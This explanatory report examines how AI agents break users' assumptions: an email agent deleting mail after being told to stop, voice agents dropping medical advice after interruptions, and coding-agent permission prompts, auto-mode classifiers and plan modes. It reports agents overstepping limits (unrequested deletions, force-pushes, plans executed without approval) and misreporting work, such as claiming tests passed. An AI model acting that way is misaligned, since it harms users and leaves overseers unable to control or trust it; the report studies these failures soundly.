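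OpenClaw has since made steer the default, according to the current version of its documentation page, *Command queue*. A message that is not a stop phrase now normally reaches the model during the run. If Yue sent "leave my inbox alone" today, the model would probably read it before choosing its next command.

But steering does not stop a tool call already in progress, and one call can do a lot of damage. The comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" suggests that Yue's agent had put a loop inside a single command. The harness treats such a loop as one tool call, however many emails it deletes.

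Suppose a command deletes 2,000 emails at ten a second, which takes 200 seconds. The user notices after 20 seconds, when 200 emails are gone, and writes "leave my inbox alone". The harness holds the message for the remaining 180 seconds, while the command deletes the other 1,800 emails, and then passes the message to the model. OpenClaw holds a steering message until the tool finishes, with no time limit, even if that takes more than two minutes.

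A message can also fail to prevent damage even if it arrives before the damage starts. When the model requests several tool calls to run one after another, OpenClaw checks for new messages before every call except the first, so that it doesn't discard a new plan before any of it has run. If the first call empties the inbox, a correction that arrives just before that call won't stop it.

The control panel now has a "Send now" link beneath a waiting message. Clicking it interrupts the running tool but not the whole run, so the model can read the message. This works only for tools that can stop safely. The documentation describes the link as part of the control panel, so it may not help someone talking to the agent through a chat app, as Yue was.

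To end a run from a chat, users still send a stop phrase or "/stop". When a user stops a whole conversation, OpenClaw cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the active run, because a message left in the queue could start a new run as soon as the old one ended.

Stopping the agent may still leave a program running, because an agent can start one in the background and go on to other work. OpenClaw's help page gives a separate procedure for such programs, which is to ask the agent to kill the process by its identification number. A user who has just managed to stop the agent may therefore have to send it another request to stop the program.

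## What is lost when patients interrupt a clinical voice agent?

A voice agent on the phone usually stops when the other person speaks, unlike Yue's email agent, which kept working when she told it to stop. But the voice agent may never go back to what it was saying, so a patient called after an operation may not hear the advice on when to get urgent help.

### How a voice agent decides whose turn it is

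Many clinical voice agents chain three programs together. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The model works from a written transcript, as a chat agent does, and the harness sets when each turn starts and ends.

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for silence. OpenAI's speech service does this by default, and the sample settings in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* end the caller's turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. Developers can instead choose a classifier that estimates from the caller's words whether the caller has finished. It waits longer after a trailing "ummm" than after a definite statement.

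Silence is a poor signal that someone has finished speaking because people often pause for longer within a turn than between turns. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. The median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between turns was 0.38 seconds when one speaker waited for the other to finish. An agent that replies after 0.5 seconds of silence would therefore cut people off at about half of their pauses and still reply more slowly than most people do.

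In 64% of speaker changes, the next person started before the last one had finished. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 turn-taking systems, and none could match human timing without too many false alarms.

### What the model receives after an interruption

When a caller interrupts, the model may have already written a whole reply, of which the caller has heard only one sentence. LiveKit's *Turns overview*, the guide to a toolkit for building voice agents, explains that the harness cuts the conversation history back to what the caller heard. OpenAI also deletes the transcript of a shortened reply, so that no unheard text stays in the model's input. Deepgram's *Interruption Handling* describes a speech service that reports the words spoken before the interruption, so that the developer can pass them to the model. LiveKit's *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption* warns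 that its estimate of what was spoken can be off by a word or two.

If the full reply stayed in the history after an interruption, the model could not tell that the caller had missed the end of it. Cutting the unheard part avoids this problem but also removes the record of what the agent was about to say. The model's next input contains a broken-off sentence followed by the caller's new words. To finish the advice, the model has to detect that the sentence is incomplete, infer what was missing and return to it.

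The user protocol is to let the agent finish before speaking. The research on conversation described earlier found that people don't do this even with each other.

### Overlaps in 35 real calls

Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, studied automated follow-up calls to patients who had had cataract surgery. In these calls, an agent asks about symptoms, answers the patient's questions and summarises what the patient has reported. The researchers reviewed 35 calls made by an agent already in use. In 20 of them, the patient and the agent spoke at once during at least one of these safety-critical parts. There were 27 such overlaps, of three types:

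- In a *transitional sub-unit* overlap, the patient takes the end of one sentence for the end of the agent's turn and replies as the agent starts the next.
- In a *recognitional* overlap, the patient guesses where a sentence is going and answers before it ends.
- In a *competitive* overlap, the patient cuts in far from any natural ending, to correct the agent or change the subject.

| Part of the call | Transitional sub-unit | Recognitional | Competitive | All types |
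|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 14 | 7 | 1 | 22 |
| Patient's questions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Summary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole call | 17 | 7 | 3 | 27 |

Even a one-word overlap can be ambiguous. In one call, the agent asked whether the patient had any pain in the eye "or is it feeling pretty comfortable", and the patient said "no" while the agent was saying "pretty". The patient presumably meant that there was no pain, but if the transcript puts "no" after the complete question, it could mean that the eye was not comfortable.

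### Four simulated interruptions

The researchers then tested language models on simulated calls, using text instead of audio. One model decided when to interrupt, and a second chose where to cut the agent's sentence and usually wrote the patient's words. The agent's history kept only what the patient had heard. Two people checked 74 of these interruptions and judged 72 realistic.

In two tests, the patient interrupted the agent's question about eye redness just before the agent named the symptom. In one, the patient said something like "no, all good there", and in the other, the patient brought up blurry vision instead. The agent failed if it never asked the full question during the call.

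In the other two tests, the patient began by asking whether it was normal to be very sensitive to bright light. A complete answer had three parts: some sensitivity is normal, significant pain in bright light or a red and painful eye needs assessment, and sunglasses help in mild cases. In one test, the patient said "okay, thanks" after the first sentence. In the other, the patient asked a new question before the agent had finished explaining when to seek help. The agent failed if any part was still missing at the end of the call.

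Ellis and colleagues tested four models. In each test, each model handled 30 calls with the interruption and 30 without, for a total of 960 calls across the tests. Further experiments with different instructions and wording brought the total to 1,360. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models tested, also scored the calls, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 117 of the 120 calls they checked. The table shows how many of the 30 interrupted calls each model failed.

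| Interruption | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness question, patient says "no" (recognitional) | 12 | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| Redness question, patient changes the subject (competitive) | 0 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Light-sensitivity answer, patient says "okay, thanks" (transitional) | 7 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Light-sensitivity answer, patient asks something else (competitive) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

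These failures were rare without an interruption. In the last test, three models gave the complete answer in all 30 uninterrupted calls, and Llama missed part of it in four.

Thirty failures out of 30 do not prove that a model always fails. When every one of *n* trials fails, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true failure rate, is

$$\frac{n}{n+1.96^2} = \frac{30}{33.84} \approx 88.6\%.$$

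This applies only to repeats of the same scenario. It does not tell us how often the models would lose other kinds of advice.

On the redness question, every model did worse when the patient said "no" than when the patient changed the subject. This is probably because "no" looks like an answer, so the agent moves on even though the patient never heard which symptom it was asking about. The difference ranged from 18 calls for Gemini to two for Llama. Ellis and colleagues therefore argue against giving a model a single score for how well it handles interruptions.

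### Advice that never came back

A call from the last test might go like this. The patient asks about bright light, and the agent replies that some sensitivity is normal while the eyes adjust to the new lenses. It starts to explain when sensitivity is a warning sign, but the patient cuts in with "Should I still have some blurriness by now?" The agent explains that blurred vision is common in the first week, then asks if there are any more questions. The patient says no, and the call ends.

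Suppose that a few days later the patient's eye is red and hurts in bright light. The agent had been about to say that these symptoms need assessment, but the patient interrupted and heard only that sensitivity to light is normal. The patient might therefore decide not to call anyone.

The model still had what it needed to finish, since its instructions included the passage on light sensitivity and the history included the patient's original question. The instructions for the symptom questions listed every symptom to ask about, which may have helped agents return to the redness question after a change of subject. The study did not test this.

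### Stronger instructions and "sorry to interrupt"

Ellis and colleagues tried to fix the worst case with a more defensive prompt. They instructed the agent to return to any unfinished content and not to "silently move on" while safety advice was undelivered. Three models still failed all ten interrupted calls, and Gemini failed nine. With only ten calls per model, the test could have missed a modest improvement. By the formula above, ten failures out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate as low as 72%.

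The patient's wording sometimes made more difference than the agent's instructions. In one version of the test, the patient interrupted the redness question with "I'm having blurry vision", and in the other with "Sorry to interrupt, but I'm having blurry vision". With the apology, Gemini's failures fell from 20 out of 30 to none. Llama's fell from 7 to 6 and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 18 to 23, but both changes could be due to chance. Haiku did not fail in either version.

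They also tested an apology on the light-sensitivity answer, with the defensive prompt in place. Haiku gave the complete advice in six more calls out of ten, Gemini in five more and GPT-5.4 mini in one more. Llama did not improve.

A model can follow an instruction to finish an interrupted answer only if it recognises the interruption, which an apology for interrupting makes explicit. This may be why the instruction and the apology worked better together for Haiku and Gemini. If so, the harness could supply the same information every time by marking where it cut off the agent's speech. The study did not cover systems that add such a marker. Ellis and colleagues suggest keeping a separate list of everything the call must cover, on which an interrupted item stays open until the agent has delivered it. They have not tested this either.

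For now, patients may get safer advice from some agents by apologising before they interrupt. This is an unstated protocol about wording, and they have no way of knowing it.

### How common is the worst case?

Only three of the 27 real overlaps were competitive, and only one of those came while the agent was answering a patient's question. Ellis and colleagues describe the test that every model failed as a worst case. The most common combination in the real calls was a transitional overlap during the symptom questions. It accounted for 14 of the 27 overlaps, but none of the four tests covered it. The combinations the tests did cover accounted for ten. The review counted overlaps but not lost advice, so it does not show how often real patients missed something important.

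The early "no" is probably the more practical concern, because it occurred seven times in 35 calls and every model often failed to recover from it. But the simulated version was harsher than the real example above, in which the patient had already heard the word "pain".

The researchers chose small, fast models and turned reasoning off because a caller will not wait long for a reply. They set a practical limit of about a second for the model to begin answering. A larger model with time to reason might notice the unfinished advice, but it might also leave the patient waiting several seconds in silence. The simulated patients all spoke English, had the same default personality and had undergone the same operation. A text simulation also leaves out tone of voice and timing, which people use to judge whether someone means to interrupt.

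### Agents that listen while they speak

*Full-duplex* agents can listen and speak at the same time. Many process sound directly instead of passing text between separate components. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents on 278 simulated customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks using text alone.

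The voice agents first took clear calls from callers with American accents who never interrupted. They then took more realistic calls with noise, varied accents, interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people in the room. The last three columns describe the realistic calls.

| Provider | Tasks completed, clear calls | Tasks completed, realistic calls | User turns interrupted | Replied or gave way when needed | Ignored sounds that needed no reply |
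|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 21% | 69% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 84% | 83% | 57% |

In one call, a customer answered "Jigsaw first" while the agent was finishing its question. The agent stopped talking and stayed silent for five seconds, until the customer spoke again. Later, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent broke off to reply.

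Interruptions explain only part of the poor results, because the agents were already far behind GPT-5 on clear calls without interruptions. They often failed to identify customers because they misheard names and email addresses, even when customers spelled them out. In the retail tasks, adding only interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour reduced OpenAI's success rate from 71% to 57% and Google's from 45% to 33%, while xAI's rose from 48% to 52%.

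Adding only accents lowered xAI's rate from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but barely changed Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the simulated customers were more patient than real ones.

### Whose pauses count as silence?

A person who stutters may be briefly unable to produce a sound, which is called a *block*. A voice agent can mistake a block for the end of a turn. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of the 59 who had used voice assistants, 36 said that being cut off kept them from using one more often.

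Apple's detector used silence and the caller's words to decide when a turn had ended. Its standard setting cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. For 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off an average of 23.8% of utterances, and it cut off more than half for seven of them. The researchers then raised the detector's threshold to suit different degrees of stuttering, which made everyone wait longer for a reply.

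| Setting tuned for | Utterances cut off | Median wait after the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

In the notation used earlier, the standard setting put fluent speakers in E and left out many people who stutter. Relying on the assumption can also make it less true. One participant said that being cut off "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse".

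If the user holds down a button while talking, the agent doesn't have to guess when the user is speaking. All 27 participants who had a device with this feature found it useful. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains how developers can turn off automatic speech detection to build such a control, but an ordinary phone call has no talk button.

Researchers have known about this problem for years, and *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) treats it as established. But people who stutter have had little say in the research. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa et al., 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists, mostly on collecting and preparing data.

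Fluent speakers also pause, for example to correct themselves. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tested three systems with a caller who said, in Spanish, "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Among the replies that showed which amount the agent had understood, GPT-Live had the corrected figure in all seven, Pipecat in one of eight and LiveKit in none of four. The words "five hundred" were missing from most of Pipecat's and LiveKit's transcripts, which could be a fault in speech recognition, turn-taking or both. The test program also misjudged pauses, talking over GPT-Live 22 times because it treated two seconds of silence as the end of the agent's turn.

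Slow speakers can also run into a limit on turn length. LiveKit has an optional setting, off by default, that makes the agent cut in when the caller's turn gets too long. The sample settings allow 100 words or 30 seconds. The voice actors in TurnBench spoke at about 205 words a minute, so they would reach both limits at almost the same time. Someone who speaks at 60 words a minute would be cut off after only 30 words. Brief pauses do not reset the count, and by default the caller cannot interrupt the agent when it cuts in.

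If an agent cuts patients off, they may also be more likely to lose medical advice. Suppose a patient blocks halfway through a question and the agent starts to answer. When the patient continues, the harness treats the rest of the question as an interruption, stops the agent and deletes the unheard part of its reply. No study here tested this combination, and all the simulated patients in *When Patients Cut In* spoke without hesitation.

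## Do people using coding agents notice prompts and modes as designers assume?

A voice agent may cut in after half a second of silence, but a coding agent's permission prompt can stay open all day. The prompt prevents damage only if the user reads the command, works out what it would do and refuses if it would do harm. Coding agents also have modes meant to limit what they do, and a user who relies on one has to know which mode is on and what it actually blocks.

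### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Neither figure proves that users aren't reading the prompts. Suppose 3 of every 100 prompts ask for something the user doesn't want. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 3 and approve the other 97, which is the same approval rate as someone who refused 3 at random. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

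The settings users choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which allows the agent to do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so even an attentive user would have seen almost no prompts in them.

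### The planted command

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

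Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic compared them with *auto mode*, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts. The second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

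Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check caught alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies to developers at work. Anthropic published the results when it announced a new default for its own product, and they support that default. The testers also had nothing to lose if a command wiped a test database, whereas a developer who might lose a month's work could look harder. On the other hand, the testers may have done better than developers would at work, because they knew someone was evaluating them and the planted command was more obviously dangerous than many that cause real damage. Still, working developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers to match the automatic check.

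The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. This fits the Therac-25 operator's testimony that she had become insensitive to frequent malfunction messages. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

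Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, for example. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions.

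### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits by surveying developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. About 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

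The figure was nearly the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. They check the code the agent produces, but a command that deletes a folder or sends a file elsewhere may leave no trace there.

Developers who knew about the risks did not read more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, and its sample was not representative. Still, the result gives designers little reason to expect that warning people about the danger will get them to read.

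Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. The user protocol therefore involves more than reading the prompt, and may require users to open another file and predict what a program will do, dozens of times a day.

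Approval clicks can also lead a harness to the wrong conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and advise against treating it as a stable preference. A tool that stops asking about a type of command because the user has approved it 20 times may be relying on the approvals the user paid least attention to.

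### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes something they care about in mostly ordinary language. A permission prompt shows a line of shell code and may be the fortieth that afternoon. The contrast suggests that people do scrutinise an agent's proposals when they are asked infrequently and can judge what is proposed. That counts against explaining the 97% as general complacency, the kind of explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised in accident reports. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines that a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review.

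But the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing. Users normally refuse a plan as a way to improve it, since they can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% may have wanted a different design and seen no danger. Nobody has reported planting a harmful step in a plan to see who catches it. A sound plan also leaves much undecided. Someone who approves "remove the unused files" has not seen which files the agent will treat as unused.

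### What the automatic check needs from the user

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Current versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan, unless a setting overrides this. Some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, run without a check. Most others go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

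This removes most of the need for users to pay attention, but it assumes that they state both permission and limits clearly enough for a model to apply them. The classifier relies on the user's messages to determine whether the user agreed to an action.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It missed about nine (17%), though with so few cases the 95% Wilson interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy.

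Anthropic's current guide, *permission modes*, explains how to word consent. If the classifier has blocked a force-push, "you can force-push" does not clear the block because the user also has to name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. A person would probably understand the shorter sentence, at least if only one branch was under discussion. The strictness makes sense given the earlier misses, but users who haven't read the guide won't know why their permission had no effect.

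Failures of user-stated limits can be harder to notice. If the user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the conversation at every check, and compaction may have removed the message. Yue's email agent apparently lost her instruction to wait this way. The classifier could lose a user's limit at the same time as the agent it is supposed to restrain, leaving only its general rules in force. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which is in the settings and doesn't depend on the conversation.

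Claude Code also starts prompting the user again after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The user may not have seen a prompt for hours and now has to judge the kind of action that the classifier keeps blocking. People may read a rare prompt more carefully, but the tester study doesn't show whether they do, because its participants saw prompts throughout.

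Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the planted commands. On the available evidence, the new default is probably safer for most users, but the minority who review each action carefully have to notice the change. In a terminal, Claude Code announces it once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default.

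### Two ways to build a plan mode

In *plan mode*, an agent investigates a task and proposes what to do before doing it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a version for spreadsheets and presents it as a way for users to keep control and catch wrong assumptions early. Users naturally take the name to mean that the agent cannot change anything yet, but this is true only if the developers built it that way.

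One method is to give the planner tools for reading and searching but none for writing, so it cannot edit a file however it interprets the user's words. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, in which the main agent starts a separate planning agent with read-only tools. The user then approves the plan or asks for changes.

OpenDev's developers first tried switching the main agent itself into a restricted mode, but it sometimes got stuck there until the user intervened. The new design fixes this, but it starts planning only if the user types "/plan" or the harness detects words such as "design" in the request. Otherwise the main agent starts work immediately with all its tools. A user who expects a plan but phrases the request differently may get finished edits instead.

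The other method is to leave the tools in place and instruct the model not to use them. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code's plan mode worked this way when he examined it in December 2025 (Ronacher, 2025, *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*). The harness added a message telling the agent that it must not make edits, along with repeated reminders that it was in read-only mode. The editing tools were still available, and the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only, but he found no enforcement beyond the instructions. The agent could also enter plan mode by itself, with the same effect as the user's keyboard shortcut.

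As long as the model makes no edits in plan mode, users cannot tell from the screen whether the harness blocks edits or the model has only been instructed not to make them. A model that has only been instructed can comply for months, but if it then misreads a message, nothing in the harness stops the edit.

According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude Code's plan mode now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The agent can still run shell commands to explore, and by default a classifier decides which ones are acceptable. Whether "plan mode on" means that edits are blocked therefore depends on an option the user chose when starting the session.

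Pressing Shift+Tab leaves plan mode, but if the plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan instead. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. Someone who tries to leave plan mode just as the approval prompt opens could start the work by accident, much as the Cursor user pressed Enter and approved a request that had only just appeared. The first approval option usually also switches the session to auto mode, so one answer can both accept the plan and end most later prompts.

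Mistakes of this general kind are common in coding tools. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues traced 430 of 3,864 bugs (11.1%) in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to wrong assumptions about how users interact with the tool or how its interface behaves. That count includes faults, such as badly drawn screens, that have little to do with a user protocol.

### When planning turned into action

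Two users of Cursor have described plan modes that began making changes. These are individual reports, and they don't show how often it happens.

The first, a forum post titled *Plan mode*, concerns a version of Cursor from January 2026. The user liked to refine complex plans by asking questions, but wrote that Cursor would often switch to Agent mode without warning and start implementing the latest message. Someone replied that this was a known issue. Plan mode had all the tools enabled, they explained, so whether Cursor kept planning or started implementing depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages. They suggested asking questions in Ask mode, which is read-only, and added that no setting strictly prevented the switch.

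The second report, *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, concerns a version from March. The agent had suggested a heading for the plan document, and the user answered "let's use it". The agent carried out the whole plan and changed files. A staff member asked how the user had configured Cursor's setting that lets the agent change modes without asking. The user posted the settings and later reported that the agent had switched modes again. The staff member could not reproduce the problem, but later wrote that an update had fixed it.

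Both reports resemble the indirect mode changes that surprised pilots, such as the one before the Airbus crash at Bangalore, because an action meant for one purpose also changed the mode. The Cursor users asked a question or accepted a heading, and the software treated it as a command to start work.

The two cases differ in what triggers the change. The Airbus's 200-foot condition was obscure but exact, so an engineer could look it up, test it and teach it. In Cursor, the trigger was how a model interpreted a sentence, which can vary from one attempt to the next, so no manual could list the phrases that were safe to type. That variation may also be why staff could not reproduce the fault.

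If a plan mode consists only of instructions, an agent can start editing while the label still reads "plan". Even a user who reads the label correctly may learn only what the harness has asked the model to do, whereas a pilot who reads the mode display correctly learns which rules the autopilot is applying.

### Controls that cover less than they seem to

Plan mode is one of many controls whose strength is hard to judge from the screen. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied 30 episodes from public bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in which an agent or its controls did something the user had not expected. Only three involved a firm control that the user had understood correctly and that then failed. In 17, the control existed and worked as built, but users could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In five more, the user had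 treated a written instruction to the model as though software enforced it.

One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, which the documentation allowed. The harness loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with a particular reading tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without loading the rules. One edit corrupted a file, and the user noticed only days later, after the damage had reached the backups. Another user turned on a "demo mode" for screen sharing. It silently disabled their project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

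The mismatch can also block work that the user wants. Some Codex users chose full access and turned off approval requests, yet the agent refused to delete files they had clearly told it to delete. A hidden setting for each task overrode the one on the screen, and with approval requests off, the users had no way to approve the deletion.

None of the 30 reports described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage was done. But Yan included only episodes with real consequences, so a user who spotted a dangerous command and refused it would be unlikely to appear. One person classified all the reports and chose well-documented cases, so the counts describe these 30 episodes, not coding agents in general. Still, the reports show that experienced developers could be wrong about what a control did, including some who had checked that it was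 on.

### Counting only the failures that people complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary work, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, up to April 2026. It defined misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. A model searched the conversations for such episodes, and a second pass discarded those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

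The most common type was a constraint violation, in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. These violations made up 32.26% of episodes in code editors and 49.49% on the command line. One developer asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration procedure. Other agents marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them.

These are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions, so they can mislead. Developers objected more often in editors (0.132 episodes per message they sent) than on the command line (0.051). Multiplying each rate by the corresponding share gives roughly 4.3 visible constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. So although violations make up more of the complaints on the command line, developers there may complain about them less often per message.

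Tang and colleagues count a broken rule only when the developer objects to it in the conversation. They therefore miss violations that the developer never discovers, such as one made during an hour of unsupervised work, and those that the developer notices and fixes without comment. People often give command-line agents longer tasks and may watch them less closely, so the logs cannot show whether the lower count for these agents reflects good behaviour or poor attention.

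Agents can make their own failures harder to notice. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they had not. In more than a quarter of these, it had also broken one of the developer's constraints. Each case is in the data because the developer discovered the misreport and objected.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But when the conversation showed how a problem was resolved, the agent corrected itself without an objection in only 3% of cases. It did so after the developer objected in 91%, and the developer took over in the rest. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low damage depends on developers continuing to check, and they doubt that this will last as agents work for longer on their own.

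## How can designers find assumptions that nobody wrote down?

The conversations that Tang and colleagues collected reveal an assumption only after a user has broken it and complained. To find assumptions earlier, designers can compare a system with what its user probably believes about it, calculate which unexpected actions it tolerates, examine its commands one at a time, or test it with simulated users who don't cooperate.

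### Comparing the machine with the user's beliefs

*Model checking* uses a program to explore every state that a simplified description of a system can reach and look for one that breaks a stated rule. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) described an autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it as two small machines, fed both the same events, and had a program search for a state in which the two did not match.

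The case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the aircraft level off at its target. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode, and because capture was no longer armed, nothing limited the climb. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only warning was a label disappearing from the display.

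Rushby's pilot has a simpler picture. Pressing the capture button arms the function, which stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot presses the button again. The two descriptions agree as long as

$$B \leftrightarrow (A \lor L)$$

where B means that the pilot believes the aircraft will level off, A that capture is armed, and L that the autopilot is already levelling off. The program found the following sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer.

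| Event | Pilot expects to level off (B) | Capture armed (A) | Levelling off (L) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Yes | No | No | **No** |

Leveson and a colleague had already studied this case by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new disagreement: a pilot who briefly held the current altitude during the climb would now disarm capture without knowing it. Rushby corrected this, and the program found another. If a pilot pressed the button again to cancel the capture after levelling off had begun, the pilot would believe it was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program checked all seven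 reachable states and found no disagreement.

Each repair created or exposed another assumption about the pilot. The search takes a fraction of a second, so designers can repeat it after every change. That could help with faults like the one in Cursor, which reportedly went away and came back.

To imitate forgetting, Rushby also added an event that flipped the pilot's belief at random, which caused many disagreements. He then gave the autopilot a light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's actions no longer led to surprises. A designer can use this test to find out whether a display makes up for a lapse of memory, but the test assumes that the pilot always looks at the light.

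The pilot's beliefs in this method are a guess. Rushby argues that a plausible guess, perhaps taken from training material, is enough because the aim is to find error-prone designs, not to describe a particular pilot's mind. Most users of AI agents have no training material, but designers can take some beliefs to try from ordinary conversation, such as "if I tell it to stop, it stops".

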